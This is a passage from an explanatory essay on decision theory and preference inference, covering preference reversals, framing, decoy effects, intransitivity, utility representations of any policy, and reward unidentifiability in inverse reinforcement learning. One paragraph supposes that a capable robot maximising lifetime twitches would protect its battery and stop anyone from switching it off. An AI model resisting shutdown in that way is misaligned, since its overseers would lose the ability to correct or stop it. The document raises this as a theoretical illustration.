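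The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear. Their 1979 article, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, lists possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and earlier experimenters being psychologists, whom participants might expect to deceive them. They designed their experiments to exclude as many of these as they could. When people chose the P bet, the prices they gave contradicted that choice 56% of the time without incentives, and about 70% of the time when real money depended on their answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found the effect in Las Vegas, even for bets that lost money on average.

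The payment method in these experiments allows one other explanation of the reversals. To encourage honest selling prices, the experimenter draws a random offer and buys the bet if the offer is at least the stated price. Naming a price therefore amounts to choosing among complicated lotteries, and an honest price is certain to be best only if the seller obeys independence. So the reversals might have come from violations of independence, as in Allais's problem.

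Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman addressed this in 1990 with a different payment scheme and an extra question. Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5. The experimenter then asks her to choose between each bet and a sure $4. If she prefers the $ bet to $4, and $4 to the P bet, her choices alone form a cycle. If she prefers $4 to the $ bet, she overpriced the $ bet relative to her choices. Only about a tenth of reversals were cycles, while about two-thirds came from overpricing the $ bet alone.

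Prospect theory with a fixed reference point gives each bet a single value V, so it cannot produce these reversals. In 2008, Ulrich Schmidt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published a version that can produce them, because a seller's reference point is the bet she already owns. An observer who uses this version to predict choices needs to know which reference point a person will adopt for each question.

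### The same outcomes in different words

The reference point can also move when only the wording changes. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option.

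Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so a utility function over numbers of survivors must rank the two programmes the same way in both versions. Prospect theory explains the difference by assuming that "saved" makes people count from a reference point of 600 deaths, so that survivors are gains, whereas "die" makes them count from no deaths, so that deaths are losses. People tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. If the reference point did not change with the wording, prospect theory would also predict the same choice in both versions.

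The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people and published the results in 2014. It found the wording effect again, but at roughly half the original size, with a standardised effect size of about 0.6 compared with 1.1.

Critics have questioned whether participants understood the two versions as equivalent. In the first, 200 people will be saved, but the fate of the other 400 is unstated, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200. In experiments published in 2014, David Mandel found that the effect vanished when he specified exact numbers. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found in their own experiments that the effect remained when they added the word "exactly". If Mandel is right, a utility function over the outcomes as people understood them might still fit their choices, but an observer would have to find out how each person had read the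 question.

### Adding an option that few people want

The third kind of change adds an option and leaves the existing two as they were. Suppose a shop sells a $600 laptop with an 8-hour battery and an $800 laptop with a 12-hour battery, then adds an $850 laptop with an 11-hour battery. The new laptop is worse than the $800 one on both price and battery life, but its battery still lasts longer than the $600 one's. In the decoy effect, adding the new laptop makes customers more likely to buy the $800 one.

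Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this in 1982. Across several kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the option it resembled by about 9 percentage points on average. A fixed ranking cannot produce this result, and neither can some common models of noisy choice. One such model, which machine-learning researchers often use, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that this model obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio between the probabilities of buying the two original laptops is exp(β(U₁ − U₂)), whatever else is in the shop.

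The decoy effect also contradicts a looser model, in which a person's ranking changes at random from moment to moment. Any ranking that puts the $800 laptop first among three laptops also puts it first when one of the other two is removed. Adding a third laptop can therefore take customers from the $800 one but can't bring it new ones, unless the addition changes the rankings.

Later experiments suggest that the decoy effect occurs in a narrow range of conditions. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described options by numbers, but generally not when people could see pictures or taste the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn obtained it reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. So the effect is weaker evidence about ordinary shopping than preference reversal is about pricing bets, although it rules out more theories where it occurs.

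### Constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic and others concluded that people facing an unfamiliar or difficult choice often have no existing preference. They construct one while answering, and the question affects the result. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson suggested that this could happen because people have several ways of deciding, such as weighing every feature or comparing options only on the most important one. Which one they use depends on the effort it takes and its likely accuracy, and both vary with how the problem is laid out. This account would also help explain why different measures of a person's attitude to risk correlate only weakly.

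Plott proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. In his view, people may answer an unfamiliar question impulsively at first, then learn what they want through incentives and feedback. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Participants valued bets in a second-price auction, where a person's bid affects whether they trade but not the price, so it is best to bid what the bet is worth to them. Reversals appeared in the first round. By the fifth, bids generally agreed with choices, and the remaining reversals no longer went mostly in one direction, as would be expected if they were random mistakes.

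However, practice did not have the same effect when people priced bets individually rather than in an auction. This suggests that the auction itself contributed to the effect, perhaps because bidders saw market prices and moved their bids towards them. Graham Loomes, Starmer and Sugden later called this possibility "shaping". If shaping is the explanation, the same people would have arrived at different values in a different market.

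Another defence of stable preferences uses a more realistic account of error. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to noise combined with the way people respond. Someone can overprice the $ bet above by $12, but is unlikely to price a bet that wins at most $4 much above $4. Pricing errors therefore need not be symmetrical, although Lichtenstein and Slovic's model assumed they were. This account could reconcile reversals with a stable ranking, but an observer would then need a separate model of error for each type of question.

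### Do people's preferences go in circles?

No utility function can describe a person who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, because it would have to give x a higher number than itself. Tversky tried to produce such cycles in 1969 with five gambles. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked almost equal, but to choose the safer gamble when comparing the first with the last, because the difference in chances was obvious.

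Tversky selected eight people from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles, and had each of them choose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it at least half the time, and several people's preferences formed cycles. Tversky held that inconsistency alone could not explain this.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), showed that a person's choices can look intransitive over time even if her ranking on each occasion is transitive. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. Her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

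If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, and only the mixture of rankings is unknown, the probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

For the academic, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value the rule allows. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would break the rule, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their choices would have no majority cycle.

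Regenwetter and colleagues re-analysed Tversky's data and found that only one of his eight participants violated the rule by a statistically significant margin. They then ran a similar experiment with three sets of gambles on 18 people whom they had not selected for inconsistency. Only one person significantly violated the rule, in two of the sets. In simulations, their test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, but those violations covered the whole range of possible choice frequencies, so mild cycles could be harder to detect.

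Breaking the rule doesn't prove that someone has cyclical preferences either. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person who always prefers x to y and y to z, but slips 5% of the time on each of those pairs and 25% of the time between x and z. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which breaks the rule. To separate slips from preferences, the paper uses response times, since people usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Its test infers a preference for x over y if, by every possible deadline, the person has chosen x at least as often as y.

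Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this test to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, and found cycles in which every preference passed it. One person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. The researchers conclude that no transitive model with noise can explain such data, if stronger preferences produce faster choices. However, each pair appeared only 20 times, so 60% means about 12 choices, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

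Cycles may be easier to find in lotteries made for the purpose. Consider three, each of which pays one of three prizes with equal probability:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

All three lotteries pay $5 on average. But if each is drawn independently, A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and so does C of paying more than A. Anyone who chooses whichever lottery is likelier to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations in which people have transitive preferences but choose with some random error.

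Cycles therefore probably exist, but in gambles like Tversky's they are too rare or too mild to show that people generally lack a ranking. However, Regenwetter and colleagues' defence of transitivity does not establish that the ranking is stable, because their model allows a person to use a different one of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles at every choice. An observer who knew the academic's timetable could predict where she would meet her student, but her past choices alone would only let the observer give odds.

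Preference reversal shows that even the odds of someone preferring one option to another can depend on the question. If people drew on the same mixture of rankings in both tasks, they would choose the P bet about as often as they priced it higher. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people chose the P bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Someone who had estimated the odds from choices would have predicted the prices badly. Language models' answers also shift with the format of the question, so estimates of their preferences have the same problem.

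## What counts as an outcome, and how any behaviour can be made to fit

An analyst can fit a single utility function to someone who chooses the P bet but puts a higher price on the $ bet, even though the two responses seem to need different functions. She does this by counting "the $ bet when choosing" and "the $ bet when pricing" as different outcomes with different utilities. SEU allows this because it takes the list of outcomes as given. If she may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, she can find a utility function to fit any behaviour.

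### A utility function for every policy

Take any agent and write down its policy π, which specifies an action for every history of what the agent has observed and done so far. Assume for the moment that the policy involves no randomness. Now define a utility function over complete histories H:

U(H) = 1 if every action in H is the one π specifies at that point, and U(H) = 0 otherwise.

The proof that π maximises expected utility takes two lines:

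1. An agent that follows π produces only histories with a utility of 1, whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is 1.
2. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better.

Any policy that has some chance of departing from π scores less than 1, so π scores strictly higher. For an agent that acts at random, the analyst can give every history a utility of 0. Every policy, including the random one, then maximises expected utility.

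In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a similar construction, which he credited to earlier writers. His version awards 1 point for each step at which the agent follows its policy. That works when the number of steps is fixed, but it can fail for an agent whose policy is to switch itself off after ten steps, because the agent might collect more than ten points by departing from the policy once and staying on. Scoring the whole history at once avoids the problem.

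Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch its arm left or right, in an order that its builder copied from a table of random numbers. The trivial utility function gives 1 to histories in which the robot follows the table, so the robot is a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Now suppose an observer has recorded a thousand twitches and wants to predict the next ten. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible continuations, each with its own trivial utility function, and all of these functions fit the record perfectly. To pick the right one, the observer would already have to know what the robot is going to do, for example from the builder's table, and then she would not need the utility function.

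A utility function that counted twitches over the robot's lifetime would be more informative than the trivial one. A capable robot with that function would protect its battery and try to stop anyone from switching it off. The trivial function doesn't imply either behaviour. If the builder's table lists another twitch for when someone reaches for the switch, twitching is the optimal response.

Shah used the construction against an argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, a system much more intelligent than us would show no inconsistencies that we could notice, so we should model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, and that describing a system as an expected-utility maximiser does not establish that it is goal-directed, because the description fits every policy. *Coherence arguments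 imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), from the research group AI Impacts, repeats the point using the example of a creature that just twitches. Shah denied that intelligence alone implies goals, but left open whether people are likely to build systems that have them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can still rule out some behaviour, but only when the same outcome appears in several choices with different probabilities, as 100 million francs does in Allais's lotteries. A complete history never appears twice, so the theorem rules out nothing when outcomes are complete histories. Shah points out that his construction involves no lotteries. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, and without them little remains except transitivity, which an analyst can always satisfy by ranking the history that actually happened above all the others.

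### Splitting outcomes to rescue a choice

With people, finer descriptions are more tempting, because they are often true. Allais's choosers take 100 million francs for certain (A) over a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing (B), but a 10% chance of 500 million (D) over an 11% chance of 100 million (C). No utility function over sums of money permits both choices. Now let u(0) be the utility of plain nothing, and u(0*) the utility of nothing after giving up a certain 100 million. Only B can lead to the second of these, so the two choices imply

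0.01 u(0*) < 0.11 u(100) − 0.10 u(500) < 0.01 u(0).

The contradiction disappears, provided u(0*) is lower than u(0). If u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2, the middle expression is −0.01, so the choices fit as long as u(0*) is below −1. Such a person would hate losing the gamble more than she would enjoy having 100 million.

That may be a fair description of some people. But the analyst can fit the opposite pair of choices, B and C, just as easily by making u(0*) higher than u(0), perhaps because the chooser would be proud of having taken the risk. Ordinary expected utility already allows the other two pairs, so with one extra outcome the theory allows all four.

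The economist Amartya Sen gave a more everyday example in 1993. A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether a second apple is available, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so no ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" can reproduce her behaviour. Her choices are consistent if "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" count as different outcomes. Customers who buy the $800 laptop only when a worse one stands beside it would also be consistent if their outcomes were described this way, although few of them would say that they wanted "a laptop with a worse one beside it".

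Sen's guest has a good reason to treat the two apples differently, while the laptop buyers apparently do not. In the early 1990s, the philosopher John Broome used this distinction to propose that outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example, Maurice, prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But between staying home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering, because staying home would be cowardly.

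Maurice's preferences look like a cycle. He can reply that staying at home after refusing a mountain is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Under Broome's rule, this reply makes his preferences consistent only if it is rational to care about the difference, as it would be if refusing the mountain were cowardly and cowardice a real fault.

Under Broome's rule the axioms again exclude some preferences, but someone has to decide which preferences are rational before applying the theory, so the axioms cannot be the whole of rationality. Broome accepted this, and used it against the view, often traced to David Hume, that reason places no limits on what a person may want. On that view every difference could justify a preference, so the rule would permit every way of splitting outcomes. The rule also does not settle Allais's problem, because people disagree about whether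 it is rational to mind having given up a guaranteed fortune.

The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. A person may pay to avoid ticket number 13, and an observer who treats that ticket as the same outcome as the others, because the preference is irrational, will mispredict her choice. To predict choices, the observer has to distinguish outcomes wherever people's preferences differ, whether or not those preferences make sense. But an observer who learns which outcomes to distinguish only by watching the choices to be explained can again make any behaviour fit.

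Describing outcomes more finely also causes trouble for the representation theorems. Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every conceivable act. That ranking would have to include an act that yields "nothing, after giving up a certain 100 million" in every state, even though anyone who chose it over a certain 100 million would be throwing away money on purpose. Maurice would need a preference between his two ways of staying at home, but nobody can offer him that choice, because offering it would change what he had refused.

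A theory can split outcomes and still make predictions that could prove wrong. Loomes and Sugden, and separately the decision theorist David Bell, did so in 1982 with regret theory, in which a person's satisfaction with an outcome depends on what the rejected option would have paid in the same state. Because the theory specifies in advance how regret works, it implies particular patterns of choice, including the direction in which cycles should run. Starmer and Sugden tested some of these patterns in 1993 and found that much of the apparent effect of regret arose because people gave more weight to an event when it was listed as two separate events. This evidence could count against the regret explanation because the theory did not allow new outcomes to be added afterwards.

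### Outcomes missing from the list

An analyst who fixes the list of outcomes beforehand has the opposite problem. A utility function fitted to sums of money contains no number for a broken promise, so it cannot predict whether the person it describes would break a promise for $100.

Savage knew that any list of outcomes leaves something out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he described a man called Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. How much Jones would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for, and on many other things he doesn't know. "Owning the convertible" is therefore an act with different results in different states of the world, though it is natural to describe it as a certain outcome. Savage called the simplified description a small world, and the full description, which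 leaves out nothing Jones cares about, the grand world. He admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic in the grand world, and he had no general rule for choosing a small one.

Choosing a bad small world can lead to false predictions even when a person obeys all of Savage's postulates within it. Suppose a woman thinks the Left and Right parties equally likely to win an election, and expects money to be worth half as much to her if the Right wins. An experimenter offers her bets on the election with cash prizes. She values a prize of utility u at 0.5 × u if it depends on the Left winning, and at 0.5 × 0.5u if it depends on the Right. The experimenter, whose small world contains only sums of money, assumes that cash is worth the same either way and infers a probability for the Left of

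0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

This figure correctly predicts all her bets for cash. It fails when the prize is a holiday she would enjoy equally under either government. The model predicts a clear preference for betting on the Left, but she doesn't mind which side she bets on.

Jones knows that holidays exist, but people also meet outcomes they have never thought of. Economists call this unawareness. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism. When someone discovers a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones stay the same. For example, a mountaineer might give a 60% chance to reaching the summit, 30% to turning back and 10% to injury. Then she hears about altitude sickness for the first time. If she gives it 20%, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. But even an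 observer who had fitted her earlier beliefs and utilities perfectly would have to guess the 20% and how bad she will think altitude sickness is, because nothing in her earlier choices implies either.

### Utilities over whole worlds

One way to avoid leaving anything out of an outcome is to make it a complete description of the world. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued against this approach in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). The view he rejects, which he calls reductive utility, holds that possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers, and that a computer could calculate this function to any desired accuracy.

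If the world consists of quarks and someone cares about something as everyday as beauty, her utility function has to depend on which arrangements of quarks are beautiful. This seems too demanding, because people who have never heard of quarks can care about beauty.

Demski's other main objection is to the requirement that utility be computable, and it uses a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. An agent gets 10 if it pushes a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. Each world is an endless string of digits, such as 000100…, where the 1 marks the day of the push. A computer can search the string for a 1 and return 10 when it finds one. But if the string contains only zeros, the search never ends, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. The preference is easy to understand, yet no program can calculate its utility for every world, so reductive utility excludes it.

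Demski prefers a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, which assigns values to events instead of worlds. For an event A that could happen with or without another event B,

V(A) = P(B given A) × V(A and B) + P(not-B given A) × V(A and not-B).

When B is rain, the formula again gives a value of 4 for the walker who leaves her umbrella at home. She can divide the rainy case further by whether she has an interview that afternoon, and keep dividing for as long as she likes, without ever having to describe a complete world. Likewise, the procrastinating agent can act on its current probability that it will ever push the button, without inspecting an endless future. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

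In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that physics is the wrong language for preferences but rejected the paper's alternative, Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. She argued that it does not explain which language the propositions should be in, or how an agent should revise the values it assigns them as it learns. She also sees no need to give up utility functions. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them but replaces ordinary expectations with a more cautious kind, though she concedes that it has problems too.

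She also doubted that uncomputable preferences matter, or that working with events makes them manageable. In her counterexample, the agent pushes the button when a randomly chosen computer program halts. A computer can calculate the probability that the agent pushes the button on any given day. But the probability that the agent ever pushes it equals the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy.

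Even if Demski is right about what preferences are, assigning values to events does not fill the gaps in an observer's list. The walker's value of 0 for leaving the umbrella in the rain is an average over everything that might happen. It could still be 0 if getting wet were a disaster on the day of an interview and rather pleasant on all other afternoons. An observer who knows only the average cannot predict what she will do on the day of the interview.

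### Simple goals and simple policies

Trivial utility functions seem illegitimate because they are so elaborate. An obvious fix is to claim that a system's behaviour fits a simple utility function. A chess program's goal can be stated in one line, while a list of its moves in every possible position would be too long to write out. When a short goal explains a long record of behaviour, it seems reasonable to expect the goal to predict the next move too.

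Making this precise is harder than it looks. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that calculates x, a standard measure of complexity. If a policy π maximises a utility function u, then "work out what maximises u and do it" is a program for π, so

K(π) ≤ K(u) + c,

where c is the length of the maximising routine, including its model of the surroundings. In the other direction, a program for π needs only a few extra lines to award a point whenever an action matches it. The trivial utility function u_π in Shah's version therefore satisfies

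K(u_π) ≤ K(π) + c′,

where c′ is the length of those extra lines. A simple goal yields a simple policy, and a simple policy yields a simple, though trivial, goal. The chess program's policy is enormous only when someone writes it out as a list. Length alone therefore cannot show that a system has a goal as opposed to a rule.

One remedy is to limit what the utility function may depend on. For a chess program it might be the result of the game, and for a thermostat the temperature of the room, but not the system's own actions. This excludes Shah's construction but not every trivial one. In a reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez observes that every object perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. So the analyst must also require the function to be simple. Fernandez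 accepts that merely being describable as a maximiser shows nothing, but claims that when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it.

In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another remedy, which is to compare how probable a system's behaviour would be if it came from a simple rule linking inputs to outputs with how probable it would be if it came from a planner with a simple goal. Suppose a robot has reached its charger in 20 rooms, taking ten steps in each and choosing among four directions at each step. A list of these steps takes 2 bits per step, or 400 bits. "Take the shortest route to the charger" may take far fewer, if the analyst already has a program for finding routes. It also predicts the route in a twenty-first room, which the list doesn't cover.

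The comparison helps less when the rule and the goal are both short, such as "turn left" and "head for the green door" in the earlier robot example. Which one is shorter may depend on whether the analyst's language already has a term for "green door". Several ordinary utility functions can also fit the same record equally well, so even a convincing case that there is some goal may not show which goal it is.

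### How much a theory rules out

Economists have a more practical way to tell whether a theory's good fit means anything, which is to make up data and check whether the theory could fit that as well. *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2026) turns this test into a measure called restrictiveness.

They applied it to the prices people put on 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. A computer generates random sets of answers, subject to two conditions. Each price must lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or a better chance of the top one must get a higher price. The researchers then choose the theory's parameters to fit each invented set as closely as possible. Restrictiveness is

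r = (theory's average error on the invented answers) / (baseline's average error on the same answers),

where the baseline prices every lottery at its average payout. A theory with r = 0 can reproduce any answers that meet the two conditions. One with r = 1 does no better on them than the baseline.

An older measure, proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1991, instead used the share of possible data sets that a theory fits exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues use a toy example to show that this measure ignores how close a theory comes to fitting the rest. The data are two numbers between 0 and 1. The first theory allows only pairs in which the second number is larger. The second theory divides the square of possible pairs into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each theory exactly fits half of all possible data sets, but every pair is close to a black square, so the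 second theory nearly fits the other half too. Its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first.

The real answers came from an experiment by Adrian Bruhin and colleagues (2010) with 179 participants. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a theory achieves when it predicts answers not used to fit it. The table also includes a figure for expected utility from Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's 2020 draft of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*. That draft calculated restrictiveness slightly differently and put it at 0.29 for prospect theory.

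| Theory | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Expected utility with u(z) = z^α (2020 draft) | 1 | 0.81 | 18% |

Disappointment aversion, a theory the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991, gives extra weight to results worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. It resembles the attempt to explain the choices in Allais's problem by counting disappointment as part of the outcome, but it is more restrictive. It rules out more behaviour than prospect theory does, including some that people exhibit.

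Prospect theory's 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the theory also removes 72% of the baseline's error on invented answers. It would have had most of this success with almost any participants who preferred more money to less. The rest suggests that the theory describes something real. Fudenberg and colleagues trace much of the rest to the parameter for people's tendency to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, which improves predictions a great deal while making the theory only modestly more flexible.

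Expected utility in this form, by contrast, rules out most conceivable answers, including many that real people give. But the figure applies only to one family of utility curves. The theory would be less restrictive if the analyst could redraw the curve freely, and r would fall to 0 if the analyst could also treat the same prize as a new outcome in each lottery.

A theory's restrictiveness also depends on the questions it is applied to. Prospect theory's figure rises to 0.57 for lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 for lotteries with six, so success with more complicated lotteries would be much better evidence for the theory than success with the simple ones experimenters usually use. Fudenberg and colleagues prefer restrictive theories partly because a flexible one can fit peculiarities of a single experiment that do not carry over to others. This is a reason to expect a restrictive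 theory that fits to transfer better, but restrictiveness itself does not measure transfer.

All these figures are for theories whose parameters the researcher can choose after seeing the data. In practice economists have a good idea beforehand of what the parameters should be, and *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* counts these expectations as part of the theory. It draws parameter values from the range that earlier studies support and uses them, without fitting, to predict the results of the Bruhin experiment. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it achieved when fitted, expected utility 85% and disappointment aversion 3%. Each percentage is relative to that theory's own fitted completeness, so expected utility's 85% does not mean that it predicted well.

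With its parameters fixed at their usual values, prospect theory became about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and remained far more accurate. Its formulas alone had ruled out little, and fixing the parameters ruled out most of the behaviour that remained. The usual values fit lotteries over gains better than lotteries over losses.

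## Why behaviour in one setting does not settle the utility function

Even if an analyst fixes the list of outcomes in advance and the chooser obeys every axiom, several utility functions may fit her choices equally well and imply different behaviour in other settings. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the available behaviour does not single out one utility function.

### Two people who bet alike

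Ann and Tom bet on tomorrow's weather. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, but money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she then needs a taxi. Tom thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, and money is worth the same to him in any weather. Consider a bet that pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it stays dry, and let a dollar on a dry day have a utility of 1. Its expected utility is

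- for Ann, 1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × y = x + y/2;
- for Tom, 2/3 × x + 1/3 × y = 2/3 × (x + y/2).

Tom values each such bet at two-thirds of what Ann does, so they rank all of them in the same order. For example, Ann values a bet that pays $100 if it rains at 100 and a bet that pays $150 if it stays dry at 75. Tom values them at about 67 and 50, so both prefer the first bet.

Now suppose they both accept a forecaster's judgement that the chance of rain is 1/2. Nothing changes for Ann. Tom now values the bet on rain at 50 and the bet on dry weather at 75, so he switches to the bet on dry weather. An observer with a record of a thousand earlier bets could not have told which of them would switch.

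If utility can depend on the state, each state s contributes P(s) × u(s, x) to the value of a bet, where P(s) is the state's probability and x is the prize in that state. Choices between bets depend only on these products. We can therefore replace P with any other probabilities Q that give no possible state a probability of zero, and replace u(s, x) with P(s) × u(s, x) / Q(s), without changing any choice.

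Savage's theorem gives a single probability function because it allows only utilities that do not depend on the state of the world. Ann's cash bets, like those of the woman betting on the election, satisfy his postulates, so his method would attribute Tom's beliefs to Ann.

More evidence about the weather may not distinguish Ann from Tom either. Suppose dark clouds are three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, and both people see dark clouds. Ann's odds on rain rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and Tom's from 2:1 to 6:1. Ann still counts money double when it rains, so both now give a dollar in the rain six times the weight of a dollar in the dry, and they keep betting alike. The observer could ask them how likely they think rain is, but their answers would be evidence about what is in their heads, and the as-if reading was supposed to work without such evidence.

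### Inferring rewards from a policy

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. The agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) whenever it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. It tries to maximise the discounted total of these rewards, in which a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This total is the utility of a whole history.

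*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates Ng and Russell's basic theorem. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, taking its action and then following the policy yields at least as much reward as taking any other action and then following the policy. These conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them because both sides are then zero. Zero reward therefore fits every policy in every environment, so no further observation can rule it out.

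Many less trivial rewards usually satisfy the inequalities too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the reward at zero in most states. That may be a sensible rule, but the policy itself gives no reason to prefer the reward the rule selects.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described another source of ambiguity in 1999, called potential shaping. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

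R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole history, these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s₀ is the starting state. The total discounted reward of every history from the same start shifts by this amount, so the best policy doesn't change. A robot that earns a little for each step towards a door, and loses as much for each step away, may therefore behave exactly like one that earns a reward only at the door.

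Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any environment dynamics (the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another), so it need not spoil predictions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified a more damaging ambiguity, in which rewards are equivalent only under particular dynamics.

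In a simple example, a robot starts in the middle of a row of three squares, with a charger on its left, a shelf on its right and a puddle below it. It makes one move, left or right, and the trip ends. Moving left always takes it to the charger. The floor on the right is slippery, so moving right takes it to the shelf 90% of the time and into the puddle 10% of the time. The table shows three possible reward functions.

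| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending at the charger | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ending at the shelf | 10 | 8 | −15 |
| Ending in the puddle | −10 | 8 | 215 |
| Expected reward for moving right, 10% chance of slipping | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected reward for moving right, 50% chance of slipping | 0 | 8 | 100 |

Under all three rewards, the robot should move right, because 8 is more than 6. The margin is also the same, so even a robot that chose the worse option more often when the options were close would behave the same way under all three. If someone then polishes the floor and the chance of slipping rises to 50%, a robot with reward A goes to the charger, while robots with rewards B and C keep moving right.

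Reward C shows how far this can go. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any two sets of dynamics, there is another reward function that is equivalent to it under the first set and gives any chosen expected rewards under the second, wherever the two sets differ. Few people would take reward C seriously, but rewards A and B are both plausible, since some robots are waterproof, and we cannot tell from the robot's behaviour on the original floor which of them is right.

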